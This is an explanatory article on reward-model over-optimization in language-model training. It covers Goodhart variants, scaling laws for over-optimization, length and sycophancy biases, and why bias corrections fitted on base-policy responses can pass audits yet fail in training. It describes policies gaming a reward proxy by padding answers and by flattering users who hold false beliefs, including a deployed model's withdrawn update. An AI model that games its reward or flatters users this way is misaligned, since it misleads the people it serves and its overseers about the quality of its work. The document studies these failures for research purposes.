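In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants. In the regressional variant, the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so choosing high scores partly chooses noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and suggests that Bayesian reasoning should be enough to handle it. The factor of 0.8 in the padding example applies this reasoning by discounting length for the share of its variance that is padding. Padding every answer is an example of the causal variant. *The Problem with Metrics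 is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes the relation between proxy and goal in this variant as non-causal, so intervening on one may not affect the other. The one-in-a-million response belongs to the extremal variant, where the relation is different at extreme values. *Embedded Agency* likens the move from regressional to extremal to the move from interpolation to extrapolation. In the adversarial variant, someone deliberately games the proxy.

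Selection alone can produce the extremal variant. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. When the error is normally distributed, the effect is weak. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal correlate negatively among the highest values of the measure. For example, a few of the base policy's answers might get stuck in a loop and repeat a sentence for thousands of words. Among ordinary answers, longer ones would still be more thorough, but nearly all of the longest answers would be loops. Selecting for length would then move the policy to lengths where length was never a good sign of thoroughness, without changing how thorough answers of any given length tend to be.

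### How the true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can go before more optimization makes it worse. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using either best-of-N or PPO. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward followed

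$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants that differ between the methods. Both curves rise and later fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results with N up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more labels, gave better true rewards.

The normal model explains why the true reward rises, but not why it later falls. Under the exact optimum, the true reward increases by $\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2}\,d$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and true reward in the base policy's responses and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward. This gain is proportional to $d$, so it never falls as $d$ grows. Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion by assuming that the proxy equals the true reward plus independent normal noise.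 They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. Their example is a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher and does the same for answers far longer than any in its training data.

Best-of-N produces this fall in true reward without editing responses or training a policy. By the argument about equal scores, it leaves the relation between score and true reward within a prompt unchanged. The bad responses must already have been among the base policy's rare, highest-scoring outputs, so a fall in true reward is not evidence of an intervention in the strict sense.

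PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same proxy reward. The exact optimum has the highest proxy reward possible for its KL divergence, so the PPO policies must have been well short of it, which is unsurprising because most of these runs had no KL penalty. PPO's departure from pure selection had mixed effects on true reward. At the same proxy reward, PPO's true reward was lower than best-of-N's early on, but it eventually reached a higher peak.

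The results on the KL penalty also fit the padding example poorly. In the example, the penalty steers the policy towards thoroughness, but Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping earlier, because the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. They also didn't measure length, tone or any other feature in these experiments, so their curves show that over-optimization happens but not which features drive it.

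*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward, it found that the formula used for PPO also fits these methods well. Over-optimization therefore doesn't require a separate reward model.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons $M$ in the preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The best true reward grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only about a quarter from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons. The data clearly rule out growth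 in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but for the smallest proxies $\log M$ fits about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$.

Their theory also implies that the amount of optimization a developer can use to capture the possible gains without risking over-optimization grows only with the logarithm of the data. However, Aouad and colleagues tested only pure selection methods, namely best-of-N and reweighting base-policy samples by $e^{r/\beta}$, and they leave policy training to future work. If training pads answers in ways that selection does not, their formula may be too optimistic for training.

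### Was the extra length padding?

Singhal and colleagues did measure a feature, length, and found that only 2% of PPO's reward gain on WebGPT occurred among answers of similar length. But this finding can't separate selection from padding. If a reward model scores answers only by length, a thorough answer and an equally long padded one get the same score, so the gain within each length bin would be near zero in both cases.

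In two further WebGPT runs with the same reward model, Singhal and colleagues rescaled the rewards or skipped updates on overlong answers, which gave average lengths of 128 and 127 tokens, against 230 for standard PPO. Simulated raters preferred these shorter answers to the standard PPO answers 49% and 48% of the time, and neither result is a statistically significant difference. The roughly 100 extra tokens in the standard PPO answers apparently added nothing the raters valued, even though the raters may favour length, which is consistent with padding. However, the run with a tripled KL penalty produced 120-token answers that won only 45% of the time, which is a significant loss.

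The runs that rewarded only length test the selection formula more directly. Their reward was highest at a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. If PPO had reached the exact optimum, its answers would have been no better than the base policy's answers of the same length to the same prompts. Picking the longest of eight base-policy answers shows roughly what selection on length can achieve.

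| Dataset | Longest of eight: tokens, win rate | PPO on length, with KL penalty | PPO on length, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 141, 48% | 118, 56% | 167, 53% |
| Synthetic dialogues | 117, 52% | 98, 64% | 163, 51% |
| Stack Exchange | 249, 57% | 252, 59% | 248, 58% |

The win rates are against ordinary base-policy answers. On Stack Exchange, selection did almost as well as training, so longer answers from the base policy probably were better there, or at least the simulated raters scored them higher. On the synthetic dialogues, as on WebGPT, training with a KL penalty beat selection while producing shorter answers, so PPO improved the answers in some way besides changing how many there were of each length. Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself, since the longest of eight answers will sometimes be rambling or repetitive, which a target length of 156 tokens would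 discourage.

So real training departs from pure selection, but not always towards padding. On the synthetic dialogues, removing the KL penalty raised the average length from 98 to 163 tokens and removed nearly all of the advantage over the base policy. This fits the padding example better than Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty does, and the two results disagree about how much the penalty helps. The difference may come from the reward, since length alone is an unusually easy target to reach with filler.

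Some evidence also supports the conjecture that training changes the easiest features first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models, and models with a tighter limit on KL divergence, extrapolated more strongly on length. Adding a length correction to the objective changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

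### Agreement and flattery

The worry with length is that a harmless correlation stops holding. Sycophancy can get worse without any intervention, even when every relation in the base policy's responses stays the same. Shapira and colleagues study prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, so agreeing makes the answer worse. If the reward model scores agreement higher, the exact optimum will contain more of it.

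For a yes-or-no feature like agreement, their covariance formula becomes

$$\text{change in the share that agrees}=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the base policy's answers that agree with the user, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among those answers, and $m_0$ is the average among answers that correct the user. If the base policy almost never agrees with a particular false belief, $p(1-p)$ is near zero, so moderate optimization changes $p$ little. Under weak optimization, whether $p$ rises or falls depends only on which group has the higher average score.

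Strong optimization can reverse that direction. Suppose half of the base policy's answers correct the user and all score 0. Of the half that agree, nine in ten score −1 and one in ten is charming enough to score 3. Agreement has the lower average score, −0.6, and under weak optimization (beta = 10) its share falls slightly, from 50% to 49%. Under strong optimization (beta = 1), the high scores of the few charming answers raise the share that agrees to 70%. A developer who checked only the average scores, or tried only weak optimization, would have expected agreement to become less common.

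Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion or a challenge from the user. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then applied best-of-N to ordinary answers from an instruction-tuned model. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the formula predicts for weak optimization.

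That is good evidence for the selection mechanism, since the score gaps come from answers written by a different model. The evidence about training is weaker. The model was more sycophantic after PPO than before, but a single comparison can't show whether PPO only selected agreeable answers the model already gave or taught it new ways to agree.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 raises the same question in a deployed product. Shapira and colleagues cite an OpenAI account that attributes a regression in behaviour to too much weight on short-term preference signals. This fits the GPT-4o case, where thumbs-up clicks were one of the reward signals. A flattering answer can earn a click at once, while the user may notice the harm from bad advice only later, or never. The clicks may have favoured flattery that the earlier model already produced occasionally, which would make the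 update an extreme case of selection. Or training may have added praise to answers that would otherwise have had none. Distinguishing the two would require training a matched model without the clicks and comparing both models' answers to the same prompts.

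## What a bias correction fitted on the base policy's responses estimates

Developers who know that a reward model overrates long or flattering answers often keep the model and subtract a correction from its scores. They usually fit the correction to the base policy's responses, so it estimates the reward model's errors on those responses. Training then changes the policy's responses, and the correction may not match the reward model's errors on the new ones.

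### Five corrections, from data to subtraction

Let $r$ be the proxy reward, $R$ the true reward and $e=r-R$ the proxy's error on a response. A bias correction is a function $h$ meant to estimate $e$, and training maximizes $r-h$ instead of $r$.

The simplest correction is a constant offset, the average difference between the proxy score and the expert label on responses that have both. It corrects a reported average but does not affect training.

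A regression lets the correction vary with length $\ell$. From the same labelled responses, the developer fits a straight line to the errors and subtracts it:

$$h(\ell)=a+b\,\ell,\qquad b=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e,\ell)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$$

Only $b$ matters for training, since $a$ is the same for every response. Developers without expert labels regress the score $r$, instead of the error, on length. Lamparth and colleagues use this version as their standard model of a correction. They regress the score on several measured features at once and subtract only the term for the feature they want to correct.

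Regressing the score on length can give a very different slope from regressing the error on length. In the earlier example, an answer's length is thoroughness plus padding, with variances of 1 and 0.25, and its quality is thoroughness alone. For the base policy's answers, a score of 0.8 points per unit of length is right on average at every length. Regressing the error on length therefore gives a slope of zero, and the correction doesn't change the score. Regressing the score on length gives a slope of 0.8, so the correction removes the whole score, including its information about thoroughness.

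Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, replace the straight line with a smooth curve, also without expert labels. The input is the length in characters and the score of every response in a batch. To find the curve's height at a given length, they take a fixed fraction of the responses, those nearest in length, and fit a line to them that gives the nearest ones the most weight. They then reduce the weight of responses whose scores lie far from the curve and fit again, several times, so that a few odd scores do not bend it. Statisticians call this locally weighted regression, or LOESS. The corrected score difference between two responses is

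$$r(y_1)-r(y_2)-\big(\hat r(\ell_1)-\hat r(\ell_2)\big)$$

where $\hat r(\ell)$ is the height of the curve at length $\ell$. Fitting 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on a single CPU.

Huang and colleagues state three assumptions. The first two are that the data contain enough responses at all the relevant lengths and that the bias changes slowly with length. The third, which is much stronger, is that expected true reward is the same at every length. This is false in the thoroughness example, where LOESS would remove the whole score just as the regression did. The method has a strength setting for prompts where the third assumption fails, and Lamparth and colleagues note that its best value on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, was about 1.4. Because full subtraction is a value of 1, this suggests that the better answers on that benchmark tend to be shorter.

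In their alignment experiment, Huang and colleagues fitted the curve on five responses per instruction, for about 60,000 instructions. They then used the corrected scores of those same responses to choose preference pairs for training. They therefore never applied the correction to responses from an updated policy, which PPO or GRPO would require.

The mechanistic reward shaping of Fein and colleagues works inside the reward model. The model's last layer turns a response into a long list of numbers $z$, and a set of weights $u$ turns that list into the score $u\cdot z$. The developer collects long and short responses to the same prompts, averages $z$ within each group and takes the difference between the two averages, scaled to a vector $v$ of length 1. Removing this direction from $z$ changes the score to

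$$u\cdot z-(u\cdot v)(v\cdot z)$$

so the correction is $(u\cdot v)(v\cdot z)$. It requires no judgements of quality, only a way to tell long responses from short ones.

The direction $v$ contains whatever differs on average between long and short responses, which may include quality. For example, a reward model's list might have just two numbers, thoroughness and padding, and its score might be exactly the thoroughness. With the variances above, the average difference between long and short responses is four times as large in thoroughness as in padding, so $v$ consists mostly of thoroughness. Removing $v$ changes the score's weight on thoroughness from 1 to 0.06 and its weight on padding from 0 to −0.24. The corrected score is uncorrelated with length, but its correlation with thoroughness falls from 1 to 0.45. Real reward models use thousands of numbers and may represent length more separately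 from content. Fein and colleagues report that their method reduces the targeted biases without degrading reward quality, so the loss in practice is probably much smaller than in this example.

Finally, a developer can simply choose a length penalty. Huang and colleagues compare their method with a penalty of 0.001 points per character, which is 0.4 points per 100 tokens at roughly four characters per token. Lamparth and colleagues train policies with penalties of 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens. These penalties are not directly comparable because reward models score on different scales, so the same coefficient can be negligible for one model and severe for another.

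The offset, the regression, the LOESS curve and the probe direction are all fitted to data, so they can go stale, meaning that refitting them on the current policy's responses would give a different result. A hand-set penalty can't go stale in this sense because it isn't fitted, but it can be wrong from the start, and the right size for it can change during training.

### Four causes of leftover error

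The average error that remains under the current policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,e-h\,]$$

If the correction is right on average for the base policy, this is the amount by which the corrected score overstates the improvement from training. Let $\phi$ be the feature or features that the correction uses. Write $m_0(\phi)$ for the average error among the base policy's responses with that feature value, and $m_\pi(\phi)$ for the same average under the current policy. Then

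$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e-h]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[m_\pi(\phi)-m_0(\phi)]}_{\text{the relation has changed}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[m_0(\phi)-h(\phi)]}_{\text{the fit was wrong}}$$

Where the base policy has data, $h$ may differ from $m_0$ by the same amount everywhere, perhaps because the developer had few expert labels or drew them from unusual prompts. This makes the average score misleading but does not affect training. If the error instead varies with the feature value, training can exploit the variation. Where the base policy writes no responses, there is no data to determine $m_0$, so $h$ is a guess.

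The relation changes when the distribution of a feature that the correction omits changes among responses with the same $\phi$, as it does under interventions. In the thoroughness example, the expert labels correctly gave a length slope of zero, so the correction leaves an error of 0.8 when a policy adds one unit of padding to every answer. Selection can also change the relation if the reward model scores an omitted feature.

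### A straight line through a curved error

Suppose the proxy's error is $0.2\,\ell^2$, with length in hundreds of tokens. The base policy's lengths have a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average error is then 0.2 × (4 + 0.25) = 0.85, and the best straight line through the errors is

$$h(\ell)=0.85+0.8\,(\ell-2)$$

On the base policy's responses, this line has zero average error and explains 97% of the variation in the proxy's error. A developer who tested it there would have little reason to try a curve. Suppose training raises the average length and leaves the standard deviation at 0.5.

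| Average length (tokens) | Average proxy error | Correction | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 300 | 1.85 | 1.65 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 3.25 | 2.45 | 0.8 |
| 500 | 5.05 | 3.25 | 1.8 |

The leftover error grows with the square of the drift, and the incentive to add words grows too. At 500 tokens, the error rises by about 2 points per 100 extra tokens, and the correction removes only 0.8 of those points. Below 200 tokens, the line subtracts too much for each extra token, so the corrected score also overrates unusually short answers.

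The relation between length and score can also flatten as responses get longer. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding that this happens beyond roughly 100 tokens in an uncorrected reward model. A line fitted to shorter answers would then subtract too much from the scores of long ones, and the trained policy might leave out steps that the reader needs.

LOESS follows a curve well where it has data, but in this example only about ten of 300,000 base-policy responses would be longer than 400 tokens, and probably none would be longer than 500. When the current policy's average is 500 tokens, half of its responses are longer than that, so the developer has to choose a rule for extending the curve. Holding it flat beyond 350 tokens would leave an error of about 2.6 points, more than the straight line's 1.8. Continuing it at the slope it has at 350 tokens would leave an error of about 0.5. Both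 rules fit the base policy's responses equally well.

### The same reward model with opposite slopes

Lamparth and colleagues built a simple model in which moving the audit set reverses a correction. The reward model's score is

$$\phi_1+\phi_2+\phi_3+\phi_1^2$$

and the true reward is $\phi_3$ alone, so $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are spurious. All three features have a variance of 1. Both in the audit set and in the base policy's responses, $\phi_1$ has a correlation of 0.3 with $\phi_2$ and 0.2 with $\phi_3$. The base policy's averages are zero.

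When the audit set's average for $\phi_1$ is also zero, the estimated reliance on $\phi_1$ is 1.000. When that average is −1.5, the estimate is −1.399, although the reward model is identical. The sign changes because $\phi_1+\phi_1^2$ has a minimum at −0.5, so the score falls as $\phi_1$ increases towards −0.5 and rises after that. The first audit set lies mostly above −0.5 and the second mostly below it. An ordinary regression would give −2 for the second audit set, but Lamparth and colleagues define reliance by a regression without an intercept, which gives −1.399.

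Because the estimated slope is negative (−1.399), subtracting it raises the weight on $\phi_1$ from 1 to 2.399, the opposite of what the developer intended. Yet at beta = 4 this correction increases the true reward of the optimized policy by 0.14, while the correction from the audit set centred at zero decreases it by 0.10. This happens because $\phi_1$ is positively correlated with $\phi_3$ in the base policy's responses, so extra reward for $\phi_1$ also selects for quality. Simulated reward models, each fitted to 100,000 comparisons, gave nearly the same numbers.

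The example is artificial and the mismatch is large, with the audit average 1.5 standard deviations from the base policy's. But it shows that a single coefficient can depend as much on the audit set as on the reward model. It also shows that a correction can fail to improve the policy even when the audit set matches the base policy and the estimate is accurate at the start of training.

### Correcting length when flattery matters too

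Suppose the error is exactly linear but depends on two features, length $\ell$ and flattery $f$:

$$e=0.5\,\ell+0.5\,f$$

Length and flattery each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the base policy, and their correlation is 0.6. Quality is independent of both, and all the distributions are normal. With $\beta = 0.5$ and no correction, the drift formula $Sc/\beta$ gives a rise of (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 0.5 = 1.6 in each feature, and the average error is also 1.6.

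A regression of the error on length alone gives a slope of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, because long answers are also more flattering. Subtracting the fitted length term leaves a weight of −0.3 on length and 0.5 on flattery. The optimized policy's average length then stays at the base level, because the negative weight on length offsets the increase in length caused by the weight on flattery. Flattery still rises by 0.64 and accounts for all of the remaining error of 0.32, but a developer who monitored only length would see no drift.

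Correcting on length alone works as well as it does because length is partly a proxy for flattery. Suppose the developer reuses the correction for a later model that has the same variances but whose flattering answers are not longer than its other answers. The table also includes the correction obtained by subtracting only the length term of a joint regression on length and flattery.

| Correlation of length and flattery | Slope subtracted | Length drift | Flattery drift | Error left |
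|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | none | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.8, from length alone | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.5, from the joint regression | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | none | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.8, from length alone | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.5, from the joint regression | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Once the correlation is gone, the slope of 0.8 is too steep. It makes answers shorter than the base policy's, does nothing about flattery and leaves more than twice as much error as before. The joint regression gives a slope of 0.5 in both cases, because it estimates the effect of length with flattery held fixed. Subtracting only its length term leaves more error than the slope of 0.8 while the correlation lasts, but less once the correlation is gone. Subtracting both of its terms would leave no error in either case, but the developer would have to know that flattery matters and be able to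 measure it.

The sign of the correlation also matters. Among the Reddit responses that Lamparth and colleagues analysed, those that sided with the poster were shorter. If the correlation in this example is −0.6, a regression on length alone gives a slope of 0.2. Subtracting it reduces the error from 0.40 to 0.32 but raises the drift in flattery from 0.40 to 0.64.

These policies only select among responses the base policy could already write, without editing them. Quality rises by the same amount with or without the correction because it is independent of both features. If flattery did lower the true reward, that loss would add to the error in the table.

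### Pooled and within-prompt estimates

A developer who pools responses from many prompts before fitting a line mixes two relations. The first compares answers to the same prompt, and the other compares the average answers to different prompts. With an equal number of responses per prompt, the pooled slope is

$$b_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{W\,b_{\text{within}}+B\,b_{\text{between}}}{W+B}$$

where $W$ is the average variance of length within a prompt and $B$ is the variance of the prompts' average lengths.

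For example, a reward model might have no length bias within any prompt. Half of the prompts are coding questions, whose answers average 400 tokens and score 5. The others are short factual questions, whose answers average 100 tokens and score 2. Lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens within each prompt, so the within-prompt variance $W$ is 2,500. The between-prompt variance $B$ is 22,500 and the between-prompt slope is 1 point per 100 tokens, so the pooled slope is 0.9 points per 100 tokens.

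Subtracting that slope removes the pooled relation. It also makes the score fall by 0.9 points for every extra 100 tokens among answers to the same question, so the correction creates a bias against length where there was none.

The policy responds only to the within-prompt part, because the normalizing constant $Z(x)$ cancels any shift $b(x)$ that all the scores for a prompt share. Training can make a coding answer longer or shorter, but it can't raise the score by turning a factual question into a coding question.

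Lamparth and colleagues measured the difference on the five public reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. They drew 64 responses per prompt from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, fitted the LOESS and probe corrections on some of the prompts and tested them on the others. On AlpacaEval, LOESS cut the absolute pooled correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037, averaged over the five models. The table shows the correlations within prompts.

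| Reward model | AlpacaEval: before | After LOESS | After probe | Maths: before | After LOESS | After probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | +0.297 | +0.015 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | +0.030 | +0.146 | +0.001 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | +0.022 | +0.112 | −0.007 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | −0.005 | +0.134 | −0.008 |
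| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | −0.024 | +0.074 | −0.013 |

On AlpacaEval, LOESS left all four newer models with a negative within-prompt correlation, as expected if the pooled curve was steeper than the within-prompt relation. On maths, it left every model with a positive correlation. This would happen if harder problems had longer solutions and lower scores, because the pooled curve would then slope downward and subtracting it would add reward for length. The four newer models' maths correlations were all close to zero before the correction and clearly larger after it.

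The probe did better on this measure, probably because its direction comes from long and short responses to the same prompt. A regression can gain the same advantage if each prompt's average is subtracted from both the scores and the features before fitting, as Lamparth and colleagues propose. This removes $b(x)$ and everything else that depends only on the prompt. It requires several responses per prompt, and scoring them with the proxy takes little compute, but having experts label them is expensive.

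A within-prompt estimate is still a correlation. In the two-number reward model above, the probe brought the correlation with length to zero by removing most of the thoroughness.

### When a correction carries over

Under some conditions, a correction from the base policy's responses stays right however far the policy moves. Suppose that the error is exactly a weighted sum $c\cdot\phi$ of the features in the regression. For any distribution of responses in which no feature is redundant, the regression gives

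$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi\,(\phi^\top c)\big]=c$$

For a linear reward model, Lamparth and colleagues derive that the averages and correlations of the features cancel, so every audit set gives the same coefficients. They added the squared term to their example so that it could show the estimate changing with the audit set.

The correction therefore needs the right functional form. If the error is quadratic in length, a straight line fails even if length is the only feature that matters, so the correction must include a quadratic term.

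The regression must also include every feature that the reward model scores. This is not enough to correct the error, because the error also depends on the true reward. In the padding example, the reward model scores only length, and the regression includes length. The correction still fails when the policy pads its answers, because the regression omits thoroughness. A developer who could measure thoroughness easily would do better to put it in the reward. Omitting a feature does no harm, however, if its relation to the included features stays the same, as it does when the policy selects on length alone.

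The last requirement is overlap: the labelled responses must cover the feature values that the current policy produces. Knowing the right form for the error reduces the need for overlap but does not remove it. Suppose the average error is linear in length, individual errors scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 1, and experts label 100 base-policy responses whose lengths have a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50. The 95% interval for the average error is about ±0.20 points at 200 tokens, but about ±1.2 at 500 tokens, because the effect of a mistake in the slope grows with distance from the mean length. Narrowing the interval at 500 tokens to ±0.20 would take about 3,700 labels on base-policy responses, or 100 labels on responses about 500 tokens long.

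## Why a corrected reward can pass its test and fail in training

The simplest test of a regression correction is to repeat the regression on the responses used for the fit. The correction always passes, because subtracting the fitted length term makes the slope on those responses zero. Developers also check that the corrected score still ranks good answers above bad ones on a benchmark. Neither check involves the policy that will train on the corrected score. Lamparth and colleagues used two theorems and two experiments to investigate how much developers can learn about that policy from such checks.

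### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies optimized from the same base policy with the same beta, one against the original proxy reward and the other against the corrected one. They measure the change in average true reward and the feature drift between the two policies in the spurious features that the correction did not target. If the correction targets length, the untargeted features might be flattery and stated confidence.

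| Change in true reward | Other spurious features unchanged | At least one other spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with drift |
| None | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Success with drift is a separate class because it is easy to mistake for plain success. For example, a length correction might improve the answers overall while also making them more flattering, and a developer who measured only overall quality would miss the change in flattery.

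Overcorrection may happen because the developer subtracts too much, in which case a smaller correction would help. It may also happen because the feature carries real information about quality, so that even a small correction does harm. Lamparth and colleagues suggest distinguishing these cases by repeating the optimization with fractions of the correction, such as a quarter and a half, and checking whether any of them raises the true reward.

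The classes ignore the direction of the drift, so the word "substitution" can be misleading. In the quadratic example, moving the audit set reversed the sign of the correction. The version that raised true reward also raised the untargeted spurious feature by 0.21. The version that lowered true reward lowered that feature by 0.15, and it counts as harmful substitution even though both spurious features fell and no new bias replaced the old one.

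### One test result, four outcomes

According to the impossibility theorem, no score that depends only on the audit set can reliably distinguish success, success with drift, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the audit set includes the true reward of every response. The proof is an example in which the audit set stays the same while the outcome changes.

Each response has three features, which we can think of as length, flattery and thoroughness. The true reward is thoroughness, and the proxy reward is the sum of all three. In the audit set, the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so a regression finds the correct weight of 1 on length. The correction subtracts length from the proxy reward, leaving flattery plus thoroughness.

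Lamparth and colleagues then apply this corrected reward to four base policies. The features have the same averages and variances under each of them, but length correlates differently with flattery and thoroughness. By the drift formula $Sc/\beta$, removing a weight of 1 on length has these effects:

$$\Delta_{\text{flattery}}=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{flattery})}{\beta},\qquad \Delta_{\text{true reward}}=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{thoroughness})}{\beta}$$

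The table gives the averages at beta = 1. The average before each arrow is for the policy trained on the uncorrected reward, and the one after it is for the policy trained on the corrected reward. The table uses a correlation of 0.25, but the proof holds for any correlation between 0 and 0.5.

| Outcome | Correlation of length and flattery | Correlation of length and thoroughness | Flattery | True reward |
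|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 |
| Success with drift | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 |
| Harmful substitution | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 → 1.0 | 1.25 → 1.0 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 |

Removing the reward for length lowers quality when long answers tend to be thorough, because the reward was helping to select thorough answers, and raises quality when long answers tend to be less thorough. Neither relation appears in the audit set, so ranking accuracy, the length slope and every other audit score are identical in all four rows.

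The four corrected policies also have the same average flattery and the same average true reward. The rows differ only in how well training on the uncorrected reward would have worked. So a developer who trained only on the corrected reward could measure both averages perfectly and still not know whether the correction had helped.

Flattery falls in both rows where it changes, so even the row for harmful substitution does not show one bias replacing another. The argument also holds when one bias does replace another. If the correlation between length and flattery in that row is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the correction raises flattery from 0.5 to 1.0 while true reward falls from 1.25 to 1.0. A negative correlation is realistic, since the Reddit responses that sided with the poster were shorter. But the sign may depend on how one measures sycophancy. An earlier abstract by Lamparth and colleagues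 described a link between length and sycophancy that reverses direction when human and model judges disagree.

### How far the impossibility extends

Every policy in the theorem is an exact optimum, so the theorem involves no padding or other intervention in the strict sense. A correction can therefore fail even if training preserves the relations in the base policy's responses, because those relations may differ from those in the audit set.

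This also limits the result, because the proof works only if the audit set differs from the base policy's responses. If it consists of those responses and beta is known, Lamparth and colleagues note that a developer can weight each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the optimized policy would do, once with the original score and once with the corrected one. In their example, the developer could measure how length correlates with thoroughness in the base policy's responses.

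The weighting becomes unreliable when optimization favours rare responses. For the corrected reward in the example, 100 labelled responses from the base policy give about as much information as 14 fresh ones at beta = 1. At beta = 0.5, 10,000 labelled responses give about as much as three fresh ones. The method also predicts the exact optimum, so it would miss any padding that real training adds.

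The theorem therefore applies most directly to public benchmarks, which score a reward model on fixed responses without accounting for which base policy a developer will train. It shows that such a benchmark cannot guarantee a good outcome, but the score may still be useful evidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimized policies against each of them. They used another reward model in place of the true reward. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. So the benchmark predicted outcomes fairly well, although reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies.

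Ranking scores also don't measure the scale of the rewards, even when the audit set matches the base policy. Corrections usually change that scale, so they change how strongly a given beta restrains the policy. In the theorem's audit set, subtracting length reduces the standard deviation of the rewards from 1.73 to 1.41, which weakens the optimization.

Much of the harm in the table comes from this weakening. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a version of the correction that rescales the scores to their old spread, which would cut the loss in the substitution row from 0.25 to 0.03. A developer could also lower beta until the corrected policy is as far from the base policy, in KL divergence, as the uncorrected one was. True reward in that row would then rise from 1.25 to 1.5, making the correction an improvement. In the overcorrection row, the same adjustment would reduce the loss from 0.5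 to 0.09. The outcome classes hold beta fixed, so a correction they class as harmful may be worth keeping at a different beta.

### What a sufficient test has to measure

The companion result is that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring the true reward and the untargeted spurious features on responses from both optimized policies. The proof is short because exactly these quantities define the outcome classes. The result is useful in practice because it identifies the data that a fixed benchmark lacks, though Lamparth and colleagues do not claim that all of those data are necessary.

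The result assumes that the developer can measure the true reward on new responses, which requires scarce expert labels. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 2 and experts label 100 independent responses from each policy. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean true reward is then about ±0.55. Narrowing it to ±0.2 would take about 770 labels per policy. A model judge is cheaper, but if it shares the reward model's biases, its scores will show an improvement whenever the proxy reward rises.

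The test also depends on a list of spurious features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and they acknowledge that this can only rule out substitution among the listed features. If the policy starts inventing quotations and nobody measures that, it can still pass the test.

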